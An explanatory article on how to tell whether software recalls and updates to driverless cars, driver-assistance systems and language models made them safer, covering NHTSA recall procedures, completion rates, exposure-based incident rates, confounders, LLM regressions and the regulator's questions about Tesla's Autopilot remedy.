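# How to tell whether a software fix to a deployed AI system made it safer

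## What does it mean to say that a software fix worked?

A software fix is a change to a deployed AI system's program that the maker sends out because the system has behaved dangerously. Driverless cars, driver-assistance systems and chatbots all receive such fixes. When the maker sends one out, it usually announces that the problem is solved. That can mean several things, some much easier to prove than others. Most of the terms for distinguishing these meanings come from car safety, because US law has for decades required carmakers to report and correct dangerous defects.

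### Defects, recalls and remedies

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, which contains the federal law on vehicle safety, counts flaws in a vehicle's performance as defects, along with flaws in its construction, components or materials. A car that drives badly can therefore be defective even if all its parts work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Its booklet for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. This includes steering parts that suddenly break but not a radio that stops working.

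A recall is the formal notice that a product has a safety defect, and it carries a duty to correct the defect at no charge. For a car, this correction, called the remedy, can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. Faulty software is often repaired through an over-the-air update, which is new software sent to the car wirelessly, and the owner may not notice it. Smith (2024) argues in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that such an update is still a recall if it corrects a safety problem, and that an easy repair does not make the underlying danger less serious. An update that only improves a car that was already reasonably safe is not a recall.

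NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether an earlier recall's remedy or scope was adequate, a question the maker's legal duties do not settle. In April 2024 it opened one into Tesla's update to Autopilot, citing crashes of cars that already had the update (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In November 2026 it opened another into Waymo's update for encounters with school buses. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

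Tesla's and Waymo's products differ in who does the driving, which affects how to judge a fix. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, Level 2 on the scale in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*. It steers and controls speed, but the person at the wheel stays responsible and has to keep watching the road. Waymo's cars have a Level 4 automated driving system, which does all the driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver. A fix to a driver-assistance system may work by changing what the driver does, for example through more insistent warnings, in which case its success depends on the responses of many drivers. A fix to an automated driving system has to change how the software itself drives.

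### What the maker might be claiming

Suppose a company runs several hundred small delivery robots on a city's pavements, and now and then one rolls into the road at a crossing without stopping. The company sends out an update and announces that it has fixed the problem. It might mean that every robot now has the update, that updated robots behave differently in tests, that they make this mistake less often on real streets, or that fewer people get hurt.

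Real announcements are often no clearer. When Waymo announced its school-bus recall in December 2025, it said it believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Better performance could mean better test results or fewer incidents on the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) paraphrased the same statement as a belief that the fixes were enough to boost safety, which is closer to a claim about harm.

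**Every robot has the update.** This is the easiest claim to check, because each robot can report its software version and the company can count. Counts for cars can be very high. By January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in its Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, by the figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). (In these reports "remedied" also covers cars that turned out on inspection not to need the remedy, and cars returned to inventory.)

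Records of installation can be wrong, though. Ford audited software repairs from two earlier recalls and found the correct software after 94.1% of the repairs in one and 86.1% in the other (Ford, *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination*, 2025). Those repairs were made through a service tool, and some cars were recorded as having a remedy that they did not have. In June 2026, Ford recalled 255,404 Focus cars for a second time because it could not confirm that an update from a 2018 recall had been installed properly (Carscoops, 2026).

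But even if the robot company's records are perfect, they contain no information about how the robots behave at crossings. The engineers may have misunderstood why the robots failed to stop, in which case every robot now has software that doesn't fix the fault.

**The robots behave differently in tests.** To support this claim, the company could run one robot with the old software and one with the new over the same twenty crossings on a closed course. The result would be stronger evidence if the engineers had not used those crossings while making the update, and if someone outside the company ran the trial. NHTSA ran a similar comparison for Tesla's remedy at its own test centre. With the camera obscured, NHTSA could not identify a difference in when driver warnings began under the old and new software. This was a preliminary test of one condition, but it shows why installation and changed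 behaviour need separate evidence.

Suppose the updated robot stops at all twenty crossings on the test course. If the old software failed only once in every 2,000 crossings, it would very probably have stopped at all twenty too, unless the course happened to reproduce whatever triggers the failure. The course also contains only the situations its designers thought of, which may not include the faded paint, parked vans and rain found in the city.

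**Failures to stop are less frequent on real streets.** The evidence for this has to come from use, and it must include both a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. For the robots, the number of crossings is a sensible measure. The incident rate is then the number of incidents for a given amount of exposure, such as 10,000 crossings.

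The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine that the company logs 30 failures to stop in March, before the update, and 12 in May, after it. That looks like a large improvement. But many of its customers are students who leave town in May, and the robots made 60,000 crossings in March and only 20,000 in May. The rate has gone from 5 failures per 10,000 crossings to 6. (A rise that small could easily be luck.)

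Good measures of exposure are harder to get for real products. When owners complain about a model of car, NHTSA weighs the complaints against the number of vehicles built and their years on the road, a rough stand-in for how much people drove them. For Waymo, it had mileage. NHTSA (2025) noted that the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and inferred partly from this that a known school-bus incident was unlikely to have been the only one. Mileage is still an imperfect measure for this fault, because a car can drive many miles in July, when schools are closed, and meet very few school buses.

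Even a fall in the true rate may have nothing to do with the update. It may be due to a confounder, which is something else that changed at about the same time and also affects the number of incidents. The city may have repainted its crossings in April, or the company may also have taken its robots off the busiest streets as a precaution. Waymo took a similar precaution in a 2026 recall over cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that the company had restricted freeway driving while the remedy was under development. A restriction like that can reduce incidents even when the faulty software hasn't changed.

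The usual safeguard is a comparison group of similar products or users without the fix, which helps estimate what would have happened anyway. If the company's robots in a second city have not had the update and their rate falls just as far, the update was probably not the reason. The comparison is less reliable the more the two cities differ.

**Fewer people get hurt.** Injuries are much rarer than failures to stop, because most robots that roll into the road don't encounter a car. A fleet may have had no injuries before the fix, in which case the count cannot fall, however good the fix is. Waymo, for example, reported no collisions related to the fault in its school-bus recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

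A fix can also prevent one kind of injury while causing another. A robot that now brakes hard at every kerb may trip the person walking behind it, and that injury won't appear in a log of failures to stop. Evidence that the fix reduced injuries overall would have to cover all injuries involving the robots, whatever the cause, and compare the rate per unit of exposure with that of a comparison group. Injuries can also fall without any improvement in the robots' behaviour, because local drivers have learned to watch out for them.

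Before deciding on its recall, Waymo reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Such figures help to compare the cars with human drivers, but they cannot show whether an update made the cars safer.

### Why learned software is harder to fix than a faulty part

For an ordinary part, installing the remedy can be nearly the same as preventing the harm. For example, NHTSA lists a wheel that cracks as a safety defect. Suppose engineers examine the broken wheels, trace the cracks to a weak alloy, and load a stronger wheel in a laboratory until it breaks. A car with the new wheel no longer has the weakness that caused the danger, and its brakes and steering work as they did before. The engineers can get this wrong, and NHTSA monitors whether remedies are adequate in every kind of recall. But if the diagnosis is right, the number of cars that get new wheels is close to the number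 made safer.

Engineers train much of the software in a driverless car or a chatbot on examples instead of writing out each rule. Its behaviour has to be described by how often it does the right thing. The robots in the example already stopped at 9,995 of every 10,000 crossings, and an excellent update might raise that to 9,999. Nobody could see that improvement by watching one robot at one crossing.

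A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can answer the same question differently on different tries. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked an older and a newer version of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Of the 425 questions on which the model's success rate had reliably changed, 179 showed no change when each version answered only once. Comparing single answers also showed 329 apparent changes, 83 of which were not reliable. A tester who asks each question once before an update and once after it can miss a real change or report one that did not happen.

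A failure may also come from an interaction between parts of the software rather than from any one part. In the case of its school-bus recall, Waymo says the cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, without it causing this fault. According to the company, a software release then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the combination led some cars to set off again past a stopped bus. Waymo released the fix with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a clear improvement afterwards would be hard to credit to any one change.

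An update can also change things other than the problem it was meant to fix. Software engineers use the word regression for something that worked before an update and fails after it. Cacioli found that overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points between the two Llama versions, but this average didn't show how much had changed in each direction. The newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, both more than chance would explain. Performance fell in physics and rose in law, psychology and economics. These were small models, and the proportions may well differ in the largest ones.

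Makers would benefit from knowing in advance where an update will do damage. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs across six pairs of older and newer models. In one example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the two versions disagreed. Some of these signals helped on some kinds of task, but none worked best throughout.

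Those were general upgrades, but in the evidence so far, narrow repairs have also damaged behavior they were not meant to change. *PatchBench* (2026) covers repairs that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. With one repair method, scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by only 0.07 points in one model and 0.52 in another, while scores on harmless requests resembling the repaired failure fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. *Trace2Skill* (2026) covers edits to the written instructions of an AI agent that works on spreadsheets. One edit fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, and another fixed 26 and broke 46. The edits had not targeted any of the broken tasks.

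The robot company therefore has to check more than the crossings. Robots that have learned to stop at painted stripes may also stop at the stripes of a loading bay, or halfway across a wide road where the paint begins again, and a test that counts only stops at the kerb would miss both.

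## Who has to show that a recall worked, and by what standard?

In the United States, a carmaker has to fix a safety defect but does not have to prove that the fix works before releasing it. The carmaker chooses the fix and then reports how many vehicles have received it. Regulators examine whether the fix made those vehicles safer only if NHTSA decides to investigate.

### From defect to remedy

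Most recalls begin with the maker. Under the U.S. Code, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government and the vehicles' owners. NHTSA can also decide that a defect exists and order a recall, after giving the maker and others a chance to argue against it. It seldom needs to, because makers usually file a recall before an investigation gets that far. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 226 new recalls and only nine new investigations from January to March 2026.

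The maker has to file a report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. This Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it, covers the defect, the vehicles affected, the risk and the planned remedy. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency's recall specialists review these reports "for completeness", then send an acknowledgement letter in which they request anything missing.

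NHTSA sent Waymo one such letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), in May 2026. Waymo was recalling 3,791 driverless cars because the software might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The agency acknowledged the recall while the remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to file a description of it later. Waymo had finished installing an interim update on every car on April 20, eleven days before it filed its report. The update changed the maps and tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could run.

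The maker also has to write to owners within 60 days, and must send NHTSA a draft of the letter at least five days before it goes out. NHTSA can therefore review the letter's wording in advance, but the remedy has no matching step. The U.S. Code requires the maker only to file its remedy programme, which the government then makes public. NHTSA, exercising the Secretary of Transportation's powers, can change the timing of repairs by rejecting the maker's planned start date or, if delay risks serious injury, ordering a faster programme.

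If the maker does not repair a vehicle "adequately within a reasonable time", the law requires it to replace the vehicle or refund the price, less depreciation. Taking more than 60 days after the owner brings the vehicle in counts as evidence of unreasonable delay. The recall sections do not define "adequately", and NHTSA's account is only a little more specific. It describes an effective remedy as one that "appropriately addresses the safety risk created by the defect".

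The missing definition matters a great deal for software that fails once in every 2,000 crossings, though hardly at all for a cracked wheel. An update that halves the failures is a real improvement but leaves half the danger in place, and neither the statute nor NHTSA's account gives a figure for deciding whether that is enough.

### What completion reports count

After the owner letters go out, the maker reports on its progress for eight quarters and then once a year for three years. Congress set this schedule in 2021; NHTSA previously required six quarters. The main figure is the completion rate, which does not take incidents into account. The Transportation Department inspector general's 2018 audit, *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight*, defines the rate as the number of vehicles remedied divided by the number recalled, leaving out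 those that have been exported, stolen or scrapped.

The share of recalled vehicles repaired is a sensible measure when the repair requires a workshop visit, because many owners never make one. NHTSA reported that 60% of the vehicles major makers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter. For the Takata airbag recalls, the auditors used NHTSA thresholds of 30% after nine months and 65% after eighteen.

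An over-the-air update can pass both thresholds within days. Tesla's Autopilot update reached nearly every recalled car, and Waymo's interim flood update reached all of them before the recall formally existed. This removes the danger that a car goes unrepaired because its owner ignored the recall letter. But a software remedy with no effect would pass them just as easily. In 2011 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that NHTSA monitored the effectiveness of recall campaigns based in large part on completion rates. If an agency relied on the same measure for software, it would give the highest ratings to the makers best able to update their cars wirelessly.

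DOT OIG found in 2018 that NHTSA did not check the completion figures either. Makers told the auditors that they collected numbers from dealerships and typed them into NHTSA's reporting tool by hand, and one company official said this had caused errors. The manager of the recall division said it had no obligation to detect incorrect reports. The auditors pointed out that NHTSA had the legal power to verify the numbers, and that the federal railroad regulator regularly audited the safety data it received.

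### How a recall query works

NHTSA classifies a recall query as an administrative investigation, which examines whether a company has met its legal duties. The query can cover a recall's remedy, its scope, and the notice to owners.

To help decide which problems to investigate, NHTSA uses a risk matrix, a grid that combines how badly a fault could hurt someone, whether the driver would get any warning, and how often it has happened. No fixed number of complaints or crashes triggers an investigation. In the generic version of the matrix, a fault that could kill without warning reaches red, the top rank, at the second of five frequency levels, while a fault that could cause only minor injuries never reaches red.

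Evidence that a remedy has failed often comes from owners. Of seven investigations into remedies that NHTSA opened between 2012 and 2016, consumer complaints prompted four, and reports from outside experts or discussions with the manufacturer prompted the other three. Crashes can also prompt an investigation, as they did in NHTSA's Tesla case.

Once a query is open, the investigator sends the maker an information request and analyses the reply. If the reply isn't enough, NHTSA can move to an engineering analysis, a longer investigation that may include vehicle inspections, tests, surveys and requests for data from competing makers. It can also take testimony under oath and subpoena records. The maker has to produce evidence at this stage, but NHTSA has to know what to ask for.

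A query can lead to a new recall. In February 2013, after 197 complaints, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether a 2009 brake-light recall had covered enough vehicles. The maker issued another recall in May 2014, increasing the number of vehicles from 8,012 to 2.4 million. If a maker resists, the government can hold a hearing on whether the maker has reasonably met the remedy requirements, and must order specific action if it finds that the maker has not.

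NHTSA can also close a query without further action, but that isn't strong evidence that the recall was adequate. In November 2009 the agency opened an investigation into the scope of Honda's recalls of Takata airbags, which could burst and throw metal fragments at occupants. It closed the case six months later, relying on Takata's explanation that the flaw affected a limited number of inflators sold only to Honda. By January 2018 the Takata recalls covered an estimated 37 million vehicles, and Takata had pleaded guilty to fraud over falsified test data. That query was about which cars to recall, but a query about a remedy can go wrong in the same way if the maker supplies most of the evidence.

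Queries are also slow. NHTSA's target is 120 days, but DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that the recall queries in a sample from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 488 days. A maker can release many new software versions in that time, so the cars may no longer be running an update when investigators reach a conclusion about it.

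### What the inspector general found about remedies

The 2018 audit, which Congress had ordered, followed the Takata recalls. DOT OIG found that NHTSA's staff generally did not question a manufacturer's choice of remedy unless they had reason to think it inadequate. That policy is defensible if the agency follows up when it does have a reason. The auditors found 24 cases between 2012 and 2016 in which staff had identified a possible safety concern about a remedy. Staff proposed investigating five of them, and management turned down all five.

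The clearest case involved rear axles that could fail. NHTSA reviewed the problem in 2013 after 40 similar complaints and decided the next year, after talking to the manufacturer, that it didn't need to investigate. Managers told staff not to act on further complaints unless they saw something "dramatic". In April 2015 an owner reported that the axle had failed after the recall repair and that the car had rolled over. NHTSA's test centre then inspected 22 repaired vehicles and found compromised rear axles in six. The agency still did not open an investigation, and it kept no record of why. Twenty-two vehicles are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but finding six compromised axles was surely a reason to inspect more.

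In another case, 19 complaints indicated that a brake-light remedy had not worked. The problem qualified for an investigation under NHTSA's risk matrix, but the agency did not open one.

The auditors also looked at how NHTSA chose remedies for technical review. A contractor who was not an engineer sorted recalls into high, medium and low priority, and an engineer reviewed the high- and medium-priority ones. The division's manager said the categories depended on how much outside attention a recall attracted, which is a poor guide to which repairs are likely to fail. The engineer kept informal notes instead of official records, so the auditors could not confirm that most of the reviews had taken place.

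Even the owner letters, which NHTSA does see in advance, could go out uncorrected. In one recall over side-impact protection, a staff member struck "marginally" and "slightly" from the manufacturer's description of the risk, but the letter that owners received still contained both words.

NHTSA accepted three of the audit's six recommendations in full and three in part. It would not agree to verify makers' information routinely. It argued that US vehicle law relies on self-certification, under which makers vouch for their own compliance and face civil and criminal penalties for false information, so it should check only when it has reason to doubt them. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, responded to the audit by accusing the agency of too often ignoring owners who give it such reasons by reporting that a recall did not fix the defect.

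NHTSA promised updated written procedures by June 2019 and published an account of its process in 2020, which lists remedy effectiveness among the things the agency may investigate. Staff in the main investigating and recall divisions rose from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. But when DOT OIG audited the agency again in 2023, it found that seven of eight investigations sampled from 2021 had missed their time targets, and that files often lacked required documents. It made 12 recommendations, and NHTSA rejected one, which called for a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers. Deputy Administrator Sophie Shulman replied that the agency does not wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer accountable (Insurance Journal, 2023). The 2023 audit was mainly about how NHTSA finds and investigates defects, so it does not show whether the agency had become better at checking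 repairs.

### What other regulators ask for

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which handles recalls of household goods, sends investigators to companies and shops to verify what they have reported. It does this in roughly 60% of product recalls, according to the 2018 audit. The investigators may also carry out a closing inspection, in which they assess any incidents since the recall.

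When a medical device is recalled, an "effectiveness check" under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules verifies that the customers the recall was meant to reach have received the notice and taken appropriate action. It does not test whether the fix works. The company can do the check by visit, phone or letter, and depending on the recall it may have to contact all of its customers, a sample or none. If a hospital confirms that it has installed an update on its infusion pumps, the recall passes the check for that hospital even if the pumps still give the wrong dose.

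The FDA's quality rules for medical devices address more directly whether a fix worked. Since February 2026 they have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires a device maker to verify that a corrective action does not harm the device's safety or performance, and to review whether the action was effective. The maker does both checks itself and keeps records that FDA inspectors can examine. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness may also need FDA clearance before release, a review that US car recalls lack.

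UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply among others, covers vehicle software updates whether or not they fix a defect. A carmaker must have its system for managing updates assessed by an approval authority. For each update, the maker has to identify the target vehicles, work out whether the change affects any system that needed official approval, and document that the software passed its verification and validation tests. If the update affects an approved system, the maker may have to go back to the authority before releasing it. These steps all happen before or during the update, and the regulation does not require a count of incidents afterwards.

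Under a November 2020 notice from China's market regulator, a vehicle maker that uses an over-the-air update to remove a defect has to file a recall plan, as it would for a workshop repair. If the update fails to remove the defect or creates a new one, the maker has to recall the vehicles again. The maker's legal duty therefore depends on whether the fix worked, but someone still has to discover that it failed.

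These checks cover different parts of what a maker might claim about a fix:

| Check | Is the fix installed? | Does the product behave differently in tests? | Does it fail less often in use? | Are fewer people hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA completion reports | Yes | No | No | No |
| NHTSA recall query | If NHTSA asks | If NHTSA asks | If NHTSA asks | If NHTSA asks |
| CPSC inspections | Yes | No | Partly, from later incidents | Partly, from later incidents |
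| FDA effectiveness check | Yes, by asking customers | No | No | No |
| FDA quality rules | Not directly | Yes, by the maker | Reviewed by the maker | Not separately |
| UN Regulation 156 | Partly, from version records | Yes, by the maker | No | No |
| China's 2020 notice | Yes | Not directly | Only if a failure comes to light | Not separately |

None of the routine checks requires incident rates per unit of exposure from before and after the fix, or a comparison group. NHTSA could demand both in a recall query, but it opens these queries for only a few recalls.

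### Would approval in advance be better?

The main argument for letting makers act first is speed. If NHTSA had to approve every remedy, an office that had about 90 staff in 2020 would have to review more than 200 recalls a quarter, and people could be hurt while a good repair awaited approval. Makers also know their products better than the agency does. NHTSA credits its regular discussions with them for recalls that now come earlier in a vehicle's life. A maker that expected months of review might be slower to report a defect.

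This is a good argument against making every fix wait for approval, but a much weaker one against checking fixes afterwards. A maker could release an update immediately, file its test results with the Part 573 report, and later report incidents and exposure alongside its completion rate. If the danger is severe and the effect of the fix uncertain, an operating restriction like Waymo's weather limits can protect people while the maker gathers evidence, though owners who paid for a feature will mind the restriction more than a robotaxi company does.

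Speed is also a disadvantage when the fix is bad. In a workshop recall, the first few hundred repairs may reveal a problem before most cars have been repaired. An over-the-air update can put the same mistake into the whole fleet in a week.

Penalties for false information give makers a reason not to lie, but a maker whose engineers have misunderstood the fault can still file an honest report about a remedy that doesn't work. In its reply to the 2018 audit, NHTSA seems to assume that such penalties are enough.

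## What did regulators ask about Tesla's Autopilot update?

In May 2024 NHTSA sent Tesla 17 requests for information about the software update that Tesla had released to stop drivers from misusing Autopilot. Together, the requests come close to a plan for a before-and-after study with a comparison group. Tesla's first set of answers is confidential, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

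### The crashes behind the recall

Autopilot was Tesla's name for two features running at once. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car for the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA22002.

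According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes from before September 2023 that allegedly involved Autopilot. They excluded 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the Tesla hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. These included all 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. In 145, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road, and left its lane. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer accidentally by moving the wheel, and the car drifted off the road.

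NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could work out when the hazard came into view for 109 of the frontal collisions. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. In 82% of the 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

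Yet these drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were engaged. A remedy therefore had to detect inattention that the existing checks missed, not just make drivers comply with those checks.

NHTSA also tested driver-assistance systems from other makers, and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use. When the driver turned the wheel, the other systems paused lane-centring, then resumed it without the driver having to do anything more. In a Tesla, turning the wheel switched Autosteer off but left the cruise control on. NHTSA examined 55 of the accidental cancellations in detail and found that 43 led to a crash in less than five seconds.

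### What the update changed

NHTSA presented its findings to Tesla in a series of meetings starting in October 2023, and on December 12 Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered cars built over eleven years. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not agree with the agency's analysis but would recall the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

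The remedy had five parts, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

| Problem | Change | Limits of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The driver cancels Autosteer by accident and doesn't notice | A new setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; an accidental override then cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default on cars already on the road |
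| The driver uses Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights | Autopilot still works on these roads |
| The driver stops paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| The driver stops paying attention during the trip | A one-week suspension after Autopilot has shut itself off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
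| The driver overlooks the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The one-pull setting changes what the car does after a mistake. The rest of the remedy depends on drivers paying more attention, or on suspending Autopilot for a week for those who don't. The remedy doesn't stop Autopilot from running on slippery roads, although loss of grip accounted for almost a third of the relevant crashes. Stricter checks near traffic controls could help in a crash like the one in Warrenton only if the car was approaching a traffic control.

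### NHTSA's four concerns

NHTSA closed EA22002 on April 25, 2024, because Tesla had issued the recall. On the same day it opened its recall query, numbered RQ24009.

NHTSA's first concern was that updated cars were still crashing. It counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed accidental cancellation of Autosteer. Most came from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing NHTSA order. The agency's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists no owner complaints, and its opening summary records no injuries or deaths in the 20 crashes.

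These crashes show that the remedy had not eliminated any of the three kinds, but not whether it had made them rarer. Twenty crashes would mean one every five million miles if the updated cars had driven 100 million miles on Autopilot by then, or one every 50 million if they had driven a billion. NHTSA had no reliable crash rate from before the recall to compare with either figure. Tesla's cars mostly transmitted crash data only if the crash set off an airbag or a similar device, and even then they needed a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna.

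Comparing the raw crash counts from before and after the update could overstate the remedy's effect, because the earlier count covers all cars with Autopilot, while the later one covers only those that already had the update. In roughly the last year covered by its earlier crash review, NHTSA put 216 crashes into the same three groups, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the update's release come to fewer than five a month. The later count was also preliminary, and NHTSA may not yet have received reports of some crashes.

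The mix of crashes doesn't show whether the update helped either. Frontal collisions made up 45% of the relevant crashes in EA22002, 31% in that last year before the recall, and 45% of the 20 crashes after the update. The match with EA22002 might suggest that the new attention checks did nothing in particular to prevent frontal collisions. The rise from 31% could easily be chance, since there were only 20 crashes after the update.

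NHTSA's second concern came from a test with the cabin camera covered, in which the update made no identifiable difference to when warnings began. The test was realistic because a driver can cover the camera with tape, and some of the recalled cars had no cabin camera. The result is evidence against the remedy for those drivers. It does not show whether warnings came sooner when the camera could see the driver, and comparing start times would not detect the larger text or the threat of suspension. NHTSA's letter does not give the speeds, roads or number of runs.

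The third concern was whether the remedy would stay in place. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the one-pull setting in a menu. They could also turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers did so while driving. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, tells those with a cabin camera and recent hardware that their car "has been remedied" if it runs the right software version. A car could count as remedied even if its driver had never turned on the one-pull setting, the part of the remedy that dealt with accidental cancellation.

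Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity of the closer driver monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot, and the period over which it sampled the driver's behaviour. NHTSA asked why Tesla had made these changes and what effects they had. Such adjustments may be improvements, but they mean that two cars with the remedy can monitor their drivers differently.

Tesla had also released related updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a car's tyres lose contact with a wet road, and another to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic has to turn. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. If either update corrected a safety defect, Tesla should have issued it through a recall. These updates make the recall remedy harder to evaluate. If hydroplaning crashes fell in early 2024, the most likely cause would be the hydroplaning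 update, but an analyst who looked only at the recall date could credit the recall instead.

### How the information request works as a study

The May 6 letter gave Tesla until July 1 to answer. Failing to respond fully could cost the company up to $27,168 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA asked for mileage so that it could turn crash counts into rates. Tesla had to report the miles driven each week since December 12, 2023, on Autopilot with the remedy, on Autopilot without it, and with Autopilot off. It also had to give monthly totals with Autopilot on and off from January 2021 up to the recall. Tesla had to break the figures down by model, model year and Autopilot hardware version.

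With the long baseline, an analyst can compare January 2024 with earlier Januaries, so that a change in the weather between autumn and winter isn't mistaken for an effect of the update. With the weekly figures, an analyst can make a better comparison, between updated cars and cars still waiting for the update in the same week. Both groups would have faced the same snowstorms and holiday traffic, at least if they were driven in similar places.

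The cars updated first also differed from the rest in other ways, because Tesla did not pick them at random. The update went first to cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware, and later to the rest. Owners could also choose when to install it, and those who installed it right away may be more careful drivers than those who waited a month. Separating the figures by hardware removes part of this problem. NHTSA also asked when each car was sent the update, when it was installed, and whether the car had a cabin camera. An analyst could use these records to check whether the cars updated early were already crashing less often before December.

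This comparison group shrank quickly. Based on the recall figures in Tesla's first quarterly report, about 209,000 cars still lacked the remedy. That fell to about 114,000 in the next report and 38,000 by the end of 2024. The first few weeks of the rollout were therefore especially useful, because many cars were driving with the new software and many others without it.

The miles with Autopilot off have a narrower use. They show whether people had simply stopped using the system, perhaps because the new warnings annoyed them, in which case the number of Autopilot crashes would fall even if each mile was as dangerous as before. They cannot show whether driving in general had become safer, because the letter asks only for crashes in which Autopilot was on at some point in the last 30 seconds. (That window is wide enough to include most crashes after an accidental cancellation, when Autosteer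 is already off.)

NHTSA also asked when each car had been enrolled in Full Self-Driving, including for free trials. Full Self-Driving is a more extensive Tesla system that the driver must still supervise, and the query excludes it. If drivers switched to it from Autopilot, some crashes could go uncounted, and without the enrolment dates an analyst could mistake this for a fall in crashes.

Several requests dealt with other confounders. Tesla had to list every change since July 2023 that might affect drivers' attention or the car's ability to detect and respond to hazards, as well as changes planned for the next 120 days. Comparing this list with the weekly crash rates could show whether an improvement began with the remedy or with something else. Tesla also had to describe every source from which it learned of reportable crashes, when it had started or stopped using each one, and how its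 search methods had changed. If it had stopped using a source in January 2024, recorded crashes could have fallen even if the actual number of crashes had not changed.

The type of road could still confound the comparison. NHTSA wanted the type of road for each crash, but its letter does not ask for mileage by type of road, though the agency planned to send Tesla a more detailed template. If the stricter checks near traffic lights led people to use Autopilot less in town, a larger share of the remaining miles would be on highways, and the crash rate might fall even if drivers were no more attentive there. That could be a real benefit of the remedy, but it would not mean that the warnings had made drivers more attentive.

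To find out whether the stricter checks prevented crashes, an analyst would need evidence of how they did so. NHTSA asked for weekly counts of warnings to put hands on the wheel, with and without the remedy, and for the number of strikes and suspensions. If the rate of warnings was the same in both groups of cars, the stricter checks had probably not changed much. A higher rate in cars with the remedy would be harder to interpret, because it could come from stricter software or from less attentive drivers. If very few drivers were suspended, suspensions could not have prevented many crashes, though the threat of suspension might have.

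The weekly number of cars with the one-pull setting turned on is especially useful. If the five accidental-cancellation crashes all happened in cars with the setting off, they would be evidence that drivers had not adopted it, but not evidence of whether it works. If the setting was on, the design would be in doubt. For each crash, NHTSA also wanted the software version, the number of warnings on that trip, the time between the last warning and the impact, and any video. A crash two seconds after a warning would point to a different fault in the remedy than a crash with no warning.

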